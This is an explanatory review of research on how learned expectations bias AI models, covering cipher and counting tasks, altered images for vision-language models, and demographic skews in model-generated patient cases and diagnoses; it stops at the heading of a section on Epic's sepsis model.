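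Simple ciphers are a typical example. In a cipher that moves each letter one place forward in the alphabet, "jogjefm" decodes to "infidel". The method is the same for every word, so someone who has mastered it can decode an unusual word as well as a familiar one.

Bayes' theorem explains how a model's learned expectations can lead it to decode a word incorrectly. For a perfect decoder, "jogjefm" can only come from "infidel", so the likelihood ratio is infinite and no prior odds can change the result. A model's decoding is less certain. Suppose it treats the letters as ten times as likely to come from "infidel" as from "infield", but has learned to expect "infield" fifty times as often. The odds then favour the wrong word by 5 to 1. Better decoding could reverse this without changing the expectation, so the accuracy gap between common and rare answers depends on both how well the model processes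 the input and what it expects.

### Ciphers and other tasks with one right answer

McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested five language models on 11 tasks of this kind in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024). The first version, *Embers of Autoregression*, appeared in 2023, when GPT-4 was among the strongest models available. For the cipher task, the researchers took ordinary sentences from a news service and made improbable ones by replacing some words and shuffling the rest. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

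GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the improbable ones. When the task was to swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it, accuracy fell from 83% on ordinary sentences to 2% on improbable ones. The statistical tests controlled for the length of the text and how common the input was, so neither explains the gap. The errors also tended towards common text. For example, GPT-4 answered that people's names "were changed" for security reasons when the correct answer was that they "were chanted for security reasons".

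Counting gave a similar result. Several models counted the words in a list most accurately when the total was a multiple of ten, and multiples of ten are especially common in text. GPT-4's accuracy correlated more strongly with how common the number was (0.84) than with how large it was (0.70).

McCoy and colleagues also varied how common the task itself was. People often post hints on puzzle forums in a cipher that moves each letter 13 places. A shift of 12 is no harder but very rare. GPT-4 was right at least half the time for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common, and less than 3% of the time for every other shift. In this case the model has had too little practice to decode the message well, so it produces text it has learned to expect. Given one message with a shift of 10, GPT-4 answered with Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

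OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, narrowed these gaps but did not close them. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%), but used far more reasoning for the second letters. Similar scores on an easy task can hide a difference in difficulty. The model sorted easier lists about equally well in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, but did better at alphabetical order when the researchers made the task harder by starting every word with the same letter.

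A short program can solve all these puzzles exactly, and McCoy and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 did much better when it wrote and ran code. The puzzles are useful mainly because their answers are certain, which makes the influence of an expectation easy to detect.

### Information that a model has but does not use

A model that fails on rare answers may be unable to do the task, or it may work out the answer and then give a more familiar one. Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues examined this question in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (2025), using Llama 3 8B, a small model whose open weights let outsiders inspect its internal calculations. They tested it on a cipher, an acronym task and counting the letters in a row of identical letters.

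The model often counted correctly when the row's length was a multiple of ten, but scored 0% at most other lengths. It also did better on ciphers and acronyms when the answer was a common word. Given the cipher text "jogjefm", it decoded all seven letters correctly, one per line, but then gave the word as "infield" instead of "infidel".

Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies. One added an instruction not to rely on prior knowledge. The other was light fine-tuning, which trained a small set of added weights on 2,000 to 8,000 examples. The table shows accuracy on questions whose answers did not appear in the fine-tuning examples.

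| Method | Counting | Cipher | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| Instruction not to rely on prior knowledge | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuning of the whole model | 37.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning of the best single layer | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The instruction contains no information about any of the answers, so if it raises counting accuracy from 11.5% to 49.2%, the model must already have been able to count many of the rows it got wrong. It is less clear that the instruction works by weakening an expectation, since it might also make the model more careful in general.

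Fine-tuning produces larger gains, but the evidence is more ambiguous because fine-tuning can teach a model a new skill as well as bring out one it already has. Keeping the test answers out of the training examples rules out memorised answers, but a model could still learn a better way to join letters. Zhang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model on two tasks whose answers are all rare in text, multiplying three-digit numbers and writing out a given number of letters. The model improved on these too, but by much less. The fine-tuned model was less accurate at counting longer rows, without the earlier peaks in accuracy at multiples of ten, as one would expect if the remaining errors came from the difficulty of the task.

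To locate the expectation inside the model, the researchers first asked the model to guess the decoded word before giving it any coded text. They then used the logit lens, a technique that converts the intermediate result of each of the model's 32 layers into scores for possible answers. In most layers, the scores for real cipher questions agreed with the blind guesses on either nearly all questions or almost none. The expectation therefore seems concentrated in certain layers, though a correlation does not prove that those layers cause the errors.

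Reliance on learned expectations was not easy to remove directly. Zhang and colleagues tried a published method that shifts a model's internal values along a single direction, away from stored knowledge and towards the prompt. Accuracy fell to 9.5% on counting and 3.9% on acronyms. Compared with the unmodified model, a second method, which removed a direction linked to word frequency, raised accuracy on counting to 19.8% but lowered it on acronyms to 6.7%.

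### Pictures that contradict common knowledge

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can learn from either that birds have two legs. Researchers add a third leg to a normal image of a bird to test whether the model counts the legs in the picture.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (*Vision Language Models Are Biased*, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini on 1,392 altered images, including three-legged birds, five-legged mammals, shoe logos with an extra stripe, and chessboards with a missing piece. All five models answered every question correctly on 66 unaltered images. On the altered images, their accuracy averaged 17% overall and 2% for animal legs. About 76% of their answers on the altered images matched the usual count or other expected answer.

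The average of 17% if anything overstates how well the models did, because one of the seven categories consists of yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which they scored 51%, about what guessing would give. The other six categories average 11%. Some of the errors, though, came from expectations set by the rest of the image rather than by training. In one category, the researchers drew grids of dots or tally marks that followed a regular pattern except in one cell, and the models often gave the number that would have fitted the pattern. They could not have learned that number from earlier pictures.

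*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), a larger collection, avoids some of these complications. It contains 554 pairs of realistic images that differ only in the number of one part, such as a rabbit's ears or a car's wheels. Most of the numbers are small, because models also miscount large groups of unfamiliar objects. The researchers tested 14 open-weight models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, with extended reasoning turned off in the main comparison.

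| Tested | Normal images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| People (majority answer of 25) | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B, the best open-weight model on altered images | not listed here | 64.6% |

The models chose from four answers. When they were wrong about an altered image, they gave the usual count 77% of the time. Random errors would have been spread more evenly over the three wrong options. The figures were similar when the models supplied the number themselves. Sonnet 5's results show why a test needs both kinds of image. It had the highest score on normal images, where recalling the usual number works as well as counting.

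The models gave the usual count for about two-thirds of the images with a part removed, but for only 22% to 36% of those with a part added.

The 17% and 49.5% scores come from different images as well as different models, so the rise between them doesn't measure a year's progress. Some of the 2025 tests required counting stripes in a small logo or the pieces on a full chessboard. People also found the 2025 tests harder, scoring between about 45% and 96% under time pressure, so some of the models' errors may be due to poor visibility. This explanation is much less plausible for *CounterCount*, where people saw each image for only a few seconds and still did almost as well on altered images as on normal ones.

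### What helps a model use the picture

When Vo and colleagues removed or substantially changed the images' backgrounds, average accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, and the share of answers that matched the expected one fell from 76% to 35%. A car around a logo helps a model recognise the brand, and recognition seems to trigger the usual answer. Asking the models to check their answers or to rely only on the image made little difference.

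Alzahrani and colleagues tried four other remedies. The gains in the table are averages on altered images, in percentage points.

| Remedy | Models | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Blur everything except the parts to count | 16 | 4.3 |
| Warn that some images contain unrealistic numbers | 16 | 4.3 |
| Allow extended reasoning | 4 | 3.8 |
| Increase the model's internal attention to the parts | 14 | 3.3 |

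Even with the warning, the models averaged only 53.8%. Blurring and the adjustment to attention also require someone to mark the relevant parts in advance, so they are better suited to diagnosis than to everyday use. Neither method adds information to the image, so their gains suggest that the models had visual information they were not using. Vo and colleagues found more direct evidence of this when a simple classifier, given the output of the models' image-processing component, answered the leg-counting question with 95% accuracy.

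In the 2025 tests, accuracy rose to about 40% as reasoning got longer, then declined. Long reasoning may not have caused the decline, because models may reason longest about the images they find hardest. When o4-mini could crop and enlarge images with software tools, its accuracy kept rising as it spent more time, but it used the tools for only 30% of questions.

Examples in the prompt had a larger effect in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026), which placed up to 32 pictures with correct answers before each question. Where possible, half the examples were normal and half altered, and each answer appeared equally often. The next table shows by how many percentage points accuracy changed when the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, received 16 examples instead of none.

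| Task | Altered images | Normal images |
|---|---|---|
| Counting an animal's legs | +29.4 | −6.3 |
| Naming an animal's colour | +18.9 | +2.3 |
| Naming a traffic sign's shape | +15.6 | +0.2 |
| Giving the direction an object faces | +39.8 | +3.0 |
| Giving the position of one object relative to another | +12.3 | +2.9 |

Across the five tasks, accuracy rose by 27.2 points on altered images and 2.9 points on normal ones. If the examples had only taught the model what form of answer to give, the two gains should have been about equal. A smaller version with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) gained 15.1 points on altered images and lost 1.6 on normal ones. Models from four other families also improved on the full set of images. The smallest models benefited less, and one became worse at judging direction in altered images.

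Wang and colleagues then blocked the parts of the model's image data that corresponded to the object's identity, such as "peacock". With no examples in the prompt, this raised Gemma 4 31B's counting accuracy from 40.9% to 58.8%. Blocking the same amount of other image data, chosen at random, helped less. This is stronger evidence than the correlations in Llama 3, because the researchers removed the suspected cause and the model made fewer errors.

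Examples did not make up for weak counting ability. They helped less with four or five legs than with smaller numbers, and they did not reliably improve counts of 8 to 16 plain shapes, which have no usual number.

Vo and colleagues had found that examples of altered animals did not help their five models, and some models even generated text questioning whether the examples were correct. The two results may differ because of the models, the number of examples or the balance of altered and normal pictures. A prompt in which half the pictures are altered implies that altered pictures are common, so the examples may change the model's base rate as well as direct its attention to the image. This could explain some of the loss of counting accuracy on normal images, although Wang and colleagues attribute that loss to the models' unreliable counting.

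### Measuring the strength of an expectation

Accuracy gaps do not show how much contrary evidence it takes to overcome an expectation. *Variable names provide priors* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this with formulas from science and engineering. One formula gives how far a beam bends under a load. For a rectangular beam, doubling the width halves the bending, while doubling the depth reduces it to an eighth.

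The researchers gave five language models worked examples in which width and depth were equal, so only the labels distinguished them, and then asked about beams with unequal values. When the researchers swapped the labels "width" and "depth", the models' predictions usually changed to match. With neutral labels, the models showed no overall preference for either relation.

Next, they replaced some examples with ones that contradicted the names. They scored predictions from +1 (full agreement with the names) to −1 (full agreement with the reversed relation). When all five examples contradicted the names, the median score was −0.24. With neutral labels, the median for the same five examples was −0.86.

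They used such results to calculate a prior weight, the share of a prediction that comes from the names rather than the examples. It runs from 0, where the names have no effect, to 1, where the examples have none. With five contradicting examples, the weight ranged across 12 tasks from 0.17 for a bending-moment formula to 1.00 for a soil-strength formula. Across models, it ranged from 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash.

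The weight of learned expectations falls as contrary evidence accumulates, so it is not a fixed property of a model or a subject. Suppose the names give odds of 81 to 1 in favour of the usual relation, and each contradicting example favours the reverse by 3 to 1. Four such examples bring the odds to even, and a fifth makes them 3 to 1 for the reverse. Without the names, one example would be enough to reach 3 to 1. Ma and colleagues fitted a mathematical model of this kind to tests in which up to five of 20 examples contradicted the names. For four of the five language models, its predictions for tests with more contradicting examples matched the results well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.997. The fit was worse for the fifth, DeepSeek-V3.2.

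The models' predictions followed the pattern of Bayesian updating but were not ideal, because the models treated each contradicting example as weak evidence. The examples came from an exact formula, so if the only uncertainty is which input plays which role, a single contradicting example should be enough to resolve it.

In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) instead removed the evidence from the input. When an input favours no answer, the model's odds are its prior odds, as in the earlier example of a mole with uninformative features.

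In one experiment, researchers asked three small models which alphabet shift had produced a coded message. The messages were random letters, so they were equally compatible with all 26 possible shifts (including no shift). The researchers converted the probability a model gave each answer to log-odds, and their estimate of the model's prior for that answer is essentially the average of its log-odds across messages. For example, if there were only two possible answers and a model gave one of them a probability of 0.9 on one message and 0.5 on another, the odds would be 9 to 1 and 1 to 1. Averaging the logarithms of these odds gives odds of 3 to 1, or a prior of 75%.

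All three models had clear preferences. Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured one shift, which Cheng and colleagues suggest may reflect the shift of 3 in Julius Caesar's cipher. This explanation is hard to distinguish from a general preference for particular numbers, because the method does not identify the source of a preference.

They also used questions about social groups whose correct answer was "unknown" because they gave too little information. Gemma 3 4B had similar scores for disability and religion on a standard bias measure, but the inferred priors showed that it usually chose "unknown" for religion and seldom did so for disability. Developers would need to know this because a model that guesses too readily has a different fault from one that rarely guesses but follows a stereotype when it does. So far the method works only when the prompts contain no evidence or the researcher can specify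 how much they contain. Ambiguous questions about people may also be less neutral than random letters.

### Whether unusual tests exaggerate the problem

Tests full of rare cases, such as rabbits with four ears, may make models look worse than they are. McCoy and colleagues chose improbable tasks on purpose, because they needed models to make enough errors to compare. They claim only that rare answers are harder than common ones, and users can't infer from that how often a model will fail.

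The objection is correct about average accuracy. If one image in a hundred were altered, the 16 models in *CounterCount* would average 91.2%, only 0.4 points less than on normal images alone. A program that ignored the picture and always gave the usual number would score 99%.

Expectations are also useful when there is little evidence. Ma and colleagues tested their five models on 20 real scientific datasets, with and without the names of the variables. Including the names raised the median R², a measure of how closely predictions follow the true values, by 0.34 when the models had five examples to learn from and by 0.04 when they had 100. The models with the strongest expectations in the formula tests also made the most accurate predictions when the examples were not enough to determine the answer.

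However, average accuracy is a poor measure of a system meant to find exceptions. Suppose a factory used such a model to find products with the wrong number of parts, treating any unusual count as an alarm. At the average rates in *CounterCount*, the alarm would have a sensitivity of 61% and a false positive rate of 8.4%. Among 1,000 products of which 10 were faulty, it would catch 6 and wrongly flag 83, for a positive predictive value of about 7%. For products with a missing part, its sensitivity would be only about one-third. The program that always gives the usual count would be 99% accurate on these 1,000 products but would miss all 10 faulty ones.

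Whether a remedy is worthwhile also depends on the base rate. Sixteen examples raised Qwen3-VL 235B's accuracy at counting legs by 29.4 points on altered images and lowered it by 6.3 on normal ones. If all errors are equally serious, the examples help only when more than about 18% of images are altered. If an error on an altered image is ten times as serious, the threshold falls to about 2%. On the other four tasks, accuracy did not fall on average for either kind of image, so there was no such trade-off.

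## Audits that compare model output with population statistics

The input determined the right answer in the tests with ciphers and altered pictures, but a request for an invented patient can have many acceptable answers. If a teacher asks a language model for a case of HIV without specifying the patient's sex or race, the model has to choose both. Researchers can repeat the request hundreds of times and compare the distribution of choices with published statistics.

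### Counting invented patients

Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, designed an audit that several later studies copied. They asked GPT-4 for patients with each of 18 diseases, using ten prompts 100 times each, and compared the 1,000 patients per disease with US figures from the medical literature. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, illustrate this comparison with HIV. If 60% of a model's HIV patients are Black but 40% of real American HIV patients are, the model over-represents Black patients by 20 percentage points.

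GPT-4 generated 1,000 patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, and 966 of them were Black. Black Americans have a higher risk of sarcoidosis, but not nearly high enough to explain that share. Rheumatoid arthritis and multiple sclerosis are more common in women, and about 96% of the patients GPT-4 generated with those diseases were women. For COVID-19 and colon cancer, which affect both sexes about equally, it generated more men than women.

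Docking and colleagues repeated the audit with two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. They collected 36,000 cases of the same 18 conditions and counted a difference of more than 20 points as significant misrepresentation.

| Model | Median difference for Black patients | Conditions misrepresented by race | Conditions misrepresented by gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +15 points | 12 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
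| o3-mini | +44 points | 14 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +31 points | 16 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

Better reasoning did not make the invented patients more representative. The comparison with GPT-4 is approximate, because Docking and colleagues used the published results instead of rerunning GPT-4. Their prompts also specified American patients, but that probably made little difference, since GPT-4's results barely changed when Zack and colleagues mentioned the United States.

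A difference in percentage points can understate how badly a model misrepresents who has a disease. About 12% of Americans are Black. If 40% of people with HIV are Black, a Black American is about 5 times as likely to have HIV as other Americans. A share of 60% would imply 11 times the risk, and a share of 84%, which is 44 points too high, would imply 38 times.

### Skews that differ between models

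Gender bias is easier to see in heart disease, because men and women have some heart conditions about equally often. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* (Krieger, Hameed and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o by asking each for 15,000 cases covering 15 conditions. GPT-4 over-represented men in 14 conditions, by an average of 30 percentage points. For example, men made up 90% of its heart failure patients, compared with about 50% in reality. GPT-4o did somewhat better, over-representing men in 11 conditions by an average of 19 points and women in the other four by an average of 17.

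Models from the same country can also err in opposite directions. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared the output of three Chinese models with national surveys for hypertension, diabetes and hepatitis B. The table shows some of its diabetes results.

| Share of diabetes patients | National figure | Qwen | Ernie | Baichuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
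| Ethnic minority | 7.5% | 20.2% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Low education | 45.5% | 14.9% | 84.1% | 27.0% |
| Low income | 43.2% | 13.2% | 61.1% | 23.1% |

A hospital that corrected Qwen's output for too few poor patients would make Ernie's worse.

Skews appear even when the prompt names no disease. In *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, Veenhuizen and O'Malley (2025) asked two OpenAI models to generate 250 simulated British patients each. Both sets differed from the census in age, sex and ethnicity, and the very young and the old were missing.

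All these audits measure the demographics of simulated patients, whereas Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, measured how ill the patients are. He gave four inexpensive models 120 descriptions that combined race, gender identity, income and relationship status, and asked the models to fill in a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 24. Across 28,800 responses, every group with a reliable benchmark scored too high, by 2.8 to 5.5 points on average. Clinicians usually consider treatment at a score of 10, which 18.2% of the simulated patients reached, compared with 7.5% of American adults. The benchmark surveys ran from 2005 to 2018. Using the 2021–2023 survey instead reduced the errors by about a point but eliminated none.

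Racial differences were smaller in these simulations than in the surveys. Black adults score 0.33 points higher than White adults in the surveys, but simulated Black patients scored 0.13 points lower than simulated White patients, a difference that was not statistically significant. A researcher relying on the simulated patients would probably conclude that there was no disparity.

A clinician reading the responses one at a time would have little reason to be suspicious. A diagnosis of depression requires low mood or loss of interest, and only 2.7% of the simulated patients with elevated scores had neither symptom, compared with 10.4% expected by chance.

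### How far the training text explains the skew

The simplest explanation is that models repeat the proportions in their training text. In *Seeds of Stereotypes*, Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024) looked for those proportions in RedPajama, a public 1.2-trillion-token collection that imitates the training data of Meta's first Llama model. They counted the racial terms within 50 words of the name of any of Zack and colleagues' 18 diseases.

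| Group | Share of racial terms near disease names | Share of US population |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 45.7% | 12.1% |
| White | 37.7% | 57.8% |
| Hispanic | 7.9% | 18.7% |
| Asian | 5.6% | 5.9% |

This resembles GPT-4's overall tendency, but the two differ for individual diseases. For hypertension, HIV, lupus and sarcoidosis, the text over-represented Black patients, and GPT-4 over-represented them much more. For hepatitis B, the text had a slight excess of Asian terms, while GPT-4's cases had a huge excess of Asian patients. Hispanic people were under-represented in the text about tuberculosis, yet GPT-4 over-represented them, which could not happen if models simply copied frequencies.

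The counts are also a rough measure. "Black" can refer to a colour, and writers often mention race only when a person isn't White. Only 8% of disease mentions had a racial term nearby. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so the comparison assumes that data resembled RedPajama.

In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) avoided the last problem by testing Pythia and Mamba, two model families trained only on a public text collection called The Pile. They counted demographic terms near the names of 89 diseases, then measured the probability the models assigned to sentences such as "[disease] patients are usually [group] in America". White was the most frequent racial term for 87 of the 89 diseases in The Pile, whereas Black was the most frequent overall in RedPajama. The two projects used different texts and word lists, and neither could reliably exclude phrases such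 as "white blood cells".

Even for models whose training text was known, the racial group that a model ranked first for a disease often differed from the group mentioned most often with that disease in the text. For gender, the rankings of larger models matched the text less closely than those of smaller models. The models' rankings still usually matched the text better than real disease rates, with which they had almost no correlation.

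That last comparison counts less against the models than it seems to, because it compares two different quantities. Chen and colleagues ranked groups by the share of each group that has a disease, but their test sentences are about which group most patients belong to. Suppose a disease affects 15% of Indigenous Americans and 8% of White Americans. Out of every 1,000 Americans, about 7 are Indigenous and 578 are White, so about 1 Indigenous person and 46 White people would have the disease. A model that assigned the highest probability to "patients are usually White" would be right about the patients but would disagree with the study's ranking.

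Models therefore seem to learn associations from training text, but the text doesn't determine how strong those associations become. Hansen and colleagues suggest that models can learn a strong link from a few passages, or connect a group to a disease through a third factor such as poverty. One sentence stating that sarcoidosis is more common among Black Americans may teach a model more than thousands of passing mentions. Docking and colleagues read DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for 20 of its cases and found phrases such as "more prevalent in", but no statistics.

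Training after pretraining also contributes. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested successive versions of the open model OLMo 2 by asking them to choose options at random with stated probabilities. The share of answers that would have to change to match those probabilities was 24% after pretraining and rose at each of three later stages, reaching 44%.

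### A typical patient or a random one

Someone who asks a model for one case of sarcoidosis may want a typical patient. If so, the model can reasonably choose the most common kind of patient every time, and auditors who combine 1,000 such answers are criticizing a distribution that nobody requested. Docking and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of their result.

*Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) reports that models made almost every psychiatric patient female, although women with depression or anxiety outnumber men by only about 1.5 or 2 to 1. Real prevalence could explain this result if the models always chose the more likely sex, though the paper argues that the result is too extreme for prevalence to explain.

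Many of the invented patients are not typical. Men are about 49% of Americans with hypertension but made up 88% of GPT-4's hypertension cases in the study by Krieger and colleagues. GPT-4, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 also over-represented Black patients with hypertension. Black patients would outnumber White ones only if their risk were nearly five times as high, which is impossible for a condition so common among adults of every race. The models may be generating patients from the group with the highest risk, which is often not the group with the most patients.

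Keough tested the defence that the models were simulating a typical patient. The most common depression score among American adults is 0 and the median is 2. The simulated patients had a most common score of 8 and a median of 7, so comparing them with a typical adult makes the error larger. A better defence is that the prompt described a screening appointment, and people at a clinic tend to score higher than the general public. Keough estimates that this would account for about half of the overall error.

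Models also fail when the request clearly asks for a random draw. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose option A with 70% probability and option B with 30%. It chose A in all 200 attempts. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of attempts, and when told not to pick 42, it chose 37 about half the time. Clearer wording alone is therefore unlikely to produce a representative set of patients.

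How much the skew matters depends on how people use the cases. A case about a Black patient with sarcoidosis works well for a single teacher. But if 100 teachers each ask GPT-4 for a sarcoidosis case, about 97 will get one about a Black patient, and their students may come to think that only Black people get the disease. The skew matters even more in simulated patient groups and synthetic training data, because users of these need the proportions to be right.

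National statistics aren't always the right target. Hansen and colleagues note that matching them could leave almost no one from small groups in the data. Pacific Islanders are about 0.2% of Americans, so a representative set of 1,000 patients would contain about two. A developer checking that a system works for Pacific Islanders would need many more. The right mix also depends on the country. When Zack and colleagues mentioned Canada or Norway in their prompts, GPT-4 wrote about more White patients for most diseases, but for both countries it still made the sarcoidosis patients mainly Black.

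### The base rates that models state and the ones they apply

A model can describe a distribution correctly and still fail to follow it. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to state the probabilities in the 70/30 task, it gave the right figures. They found the same gap with 100 questions from American opinion surveys. When they asked GPT-4o to answer as 100 different people, 46% of the answers would have had to change to match the real survey. The figure fell to 22% when they asked it once for the overall distribution.

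*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) describes a "knowledge-behavior gap" between the probabilities a model states and what it generates, and warns against using the stated probabilities to predict the output. An auditor who only asks a model what share of sarcoidosis patients are Black could get an accurate answer and miss the skew in the patient cases the model generates.

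*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) compares the base rates that models state with their judgments about individuals. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were told about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The median estimate of the probability that the man was the doctor was 73% for GPT-4o and about 67% for Claude. The models were then told that one of the two had performed surgery, and they revised their estimates. They also estimated what share of doctors and of nurses perform surgery.

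In at least 99% of sessions, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero. If no nurses perform surgery, then by Bayes' theorem the person who operated must be the doctor, whatever the base rate. Claude's answer depended partly on whether it had already estimated those shares. It gave the correct 100% in all 210 sessions when it had, but its median answer was 95% when it estimated them last.

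In a second experiment, the models first solved a similar problem about pilots, again using gender base rates. They then rated a person who had judged a man more likely to be a doctor than a woman, although both had performed surgery. On scales from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness, GPT-4o's median rating was 2 and Claude's was 1. People who had done the same task gave medians of 3 or 4.

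Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, but the models had some grounds for disagreeing with the person they criticised. By the models' own figures in the first experiment, anyone who has performed surgery is certain to be a doctor, man or woman, so that person's claim was wrong. The claim would be right if a few nurses operated. Suppose 30% of doctors and 1% of nurses did, and the man had a 73% chance of being the doctor before surgery was mentioned. The probability would then be 98.8% for a man who operated and 91.7% for a woman who did. The models' arithmetic could justify a low rating for accuracy, but not the lowest possible rating for fairness, which Claude gave every time.

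### From invented patients to real diagnoses

A model that writes unrepresentative cases could still diagnose patients well, because symptoms and test results may outweigh what it has learned about race or sex. To test this, researchers give a model the same case several times, changing only the patient's demographics, and compare the diagnoses.

Zack and colleagues varied the patient's race and gender in 19 teaching cases, chosen so that neither should affect the list of likely diagnoses. GPT-4's ranking of the correct diagnosis changed significantly in seven of them. In one, a sexually active teenager had a sore throat caused by infectious mononucleosis. GPT-4 ranked that diagnosis first for every White patient, but for only 64% of Hispanic and Asian men, and ranked gonorrhoea of the throat first for the rest.

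If a disease is more common in men, a man should get a higher probability of having it than a woman with the same symptoms, so a difference between groups is not always an error. Krieger and colleagues swapped the gender in 50 real hospital notes and found that GPT-4o's accuracy changed significantly in 11. It did worse for women in eight and for men in three. The largest gap was for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery, which GPT-4o ranked 6.2 on average for men and 9.1 for women. Men have this condition more often, so some gap may be justified. The differences in Zack and colleagues' study are harder to defend, because GPT-4 did not consistently rank the correct disease higher for the groups in which it was more common.

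Other studies found less evidence of bias. Ito, Kadomatsu and colleagues (2023), in *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4*, found no significant racial difference in diagnostic accuracy on typical cases. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, covers 11 studies of racial bias, which had mixed results. Liu and colleagues tested Chinese models and found that demographics changed the ranking of the correct diagnosis in 11 of 19 cases but did not consistently disadvantage any one group.

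Xing and Gouliev (2025) ran both kinds of test on five models in *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*. The second column of the table shows how far the racial mix of each model's invented patients was from US figures, as an average chi-square statistic over ten diseases, where zero is a perfect match. The third column gives the number of significant racial differences in diagnosis, based on ten hospital cases.

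| Model | Deviation in invented cases | Significant differences in diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 152 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 164 | 0 |
| Grok 3 | 170 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 | 184 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 211 | 2 |

The two models with the most representative patients also had no significant differences in diagnosis, but among the other three, those with less representative patients did better on diagnosis. Five models are too few to settle whether unrepresentative patients and differences in diagnosis are related.

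None of these studies checked whether the diseases with the most skewed generated cases also have the largest errors in diagnosis, which would be a stronger test. If a model that made 84% of its HIV patients Black used the same association in diagnosis, it would overstate a Black patient's odds of HIV, relative to other patients' odds, about eightfold.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Prompt instructions have worked poorly as a way to make model output match population statistics. When Zack and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider how common each disease is in different groups, the cases it generated hardly changed. When they told it to avoid bias, it over-represented women and Black patients for every disease, regardless of the real figures. Xing and Gouliev instructed their five models to follow the published racial distributions, but every model deviated significantly from them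 on all ten diseases.

Asking a model for the whole distribution at once works better than asking for one choice at a time. In five simple tasks, GPT-4o's single choices were on average 52% away from the target, whereas a list of examples or a set of probabilities was 3% away. Jang and colleagues also varied the wording of the question and the order of the options, which reduced the error by 21% in survey simulations that need a separate answer from each imaginary person. They did not test either method on patient cases.

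Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, changed the model itself. Before training, a small version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 gave heads a probability of 68% for a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time. Their method generates a group of answers to the same prompt and gives each answer a reward of

2 × (target share of that answer − its share among the other answers)

If tails should come up 30% of the time but makes up only 10% of the other answers, an answer of "tails" earns 0.4, while an answer of "heads" loses 0.4 because heads makes up 90% instead of 70%. Training therefore makes rare answers more common until the shares match. After one to three hours of training on a graphics processor, the model's probability of heads for the biased coin fell to 4%. That is still eight times too high, but the improvement is far larger than Arabi and colleagues got from the best method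 without training, which removed 19% of the error. The trained model also did better on kinds of distributions it was not trained on, and it largely kept its other abilities.

For diagnosis, Xing and Gouliev let DeepSeek V3 search the web and a library of cases with experts' lists of diagnoses. The average difference in rank between racial groups fell from 0.26 to 0.16 places, though not every measure improved. DeepSeek V3 had no significant differences between groups even without these sources, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a library would help a model like Grok 3, which had eight significant differences.

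## Observations of deployed systems: hospital predictions and searches for rare events

Hospitals and police forces release results from systems in daily use, where the base rate may change at the same time as the patients, the records and the habits of the staff. A change in the base rate alone does not affect the AUC, so if a model's AUC falls at a new hospital, something else has changed.

### Epic's first sepsis model

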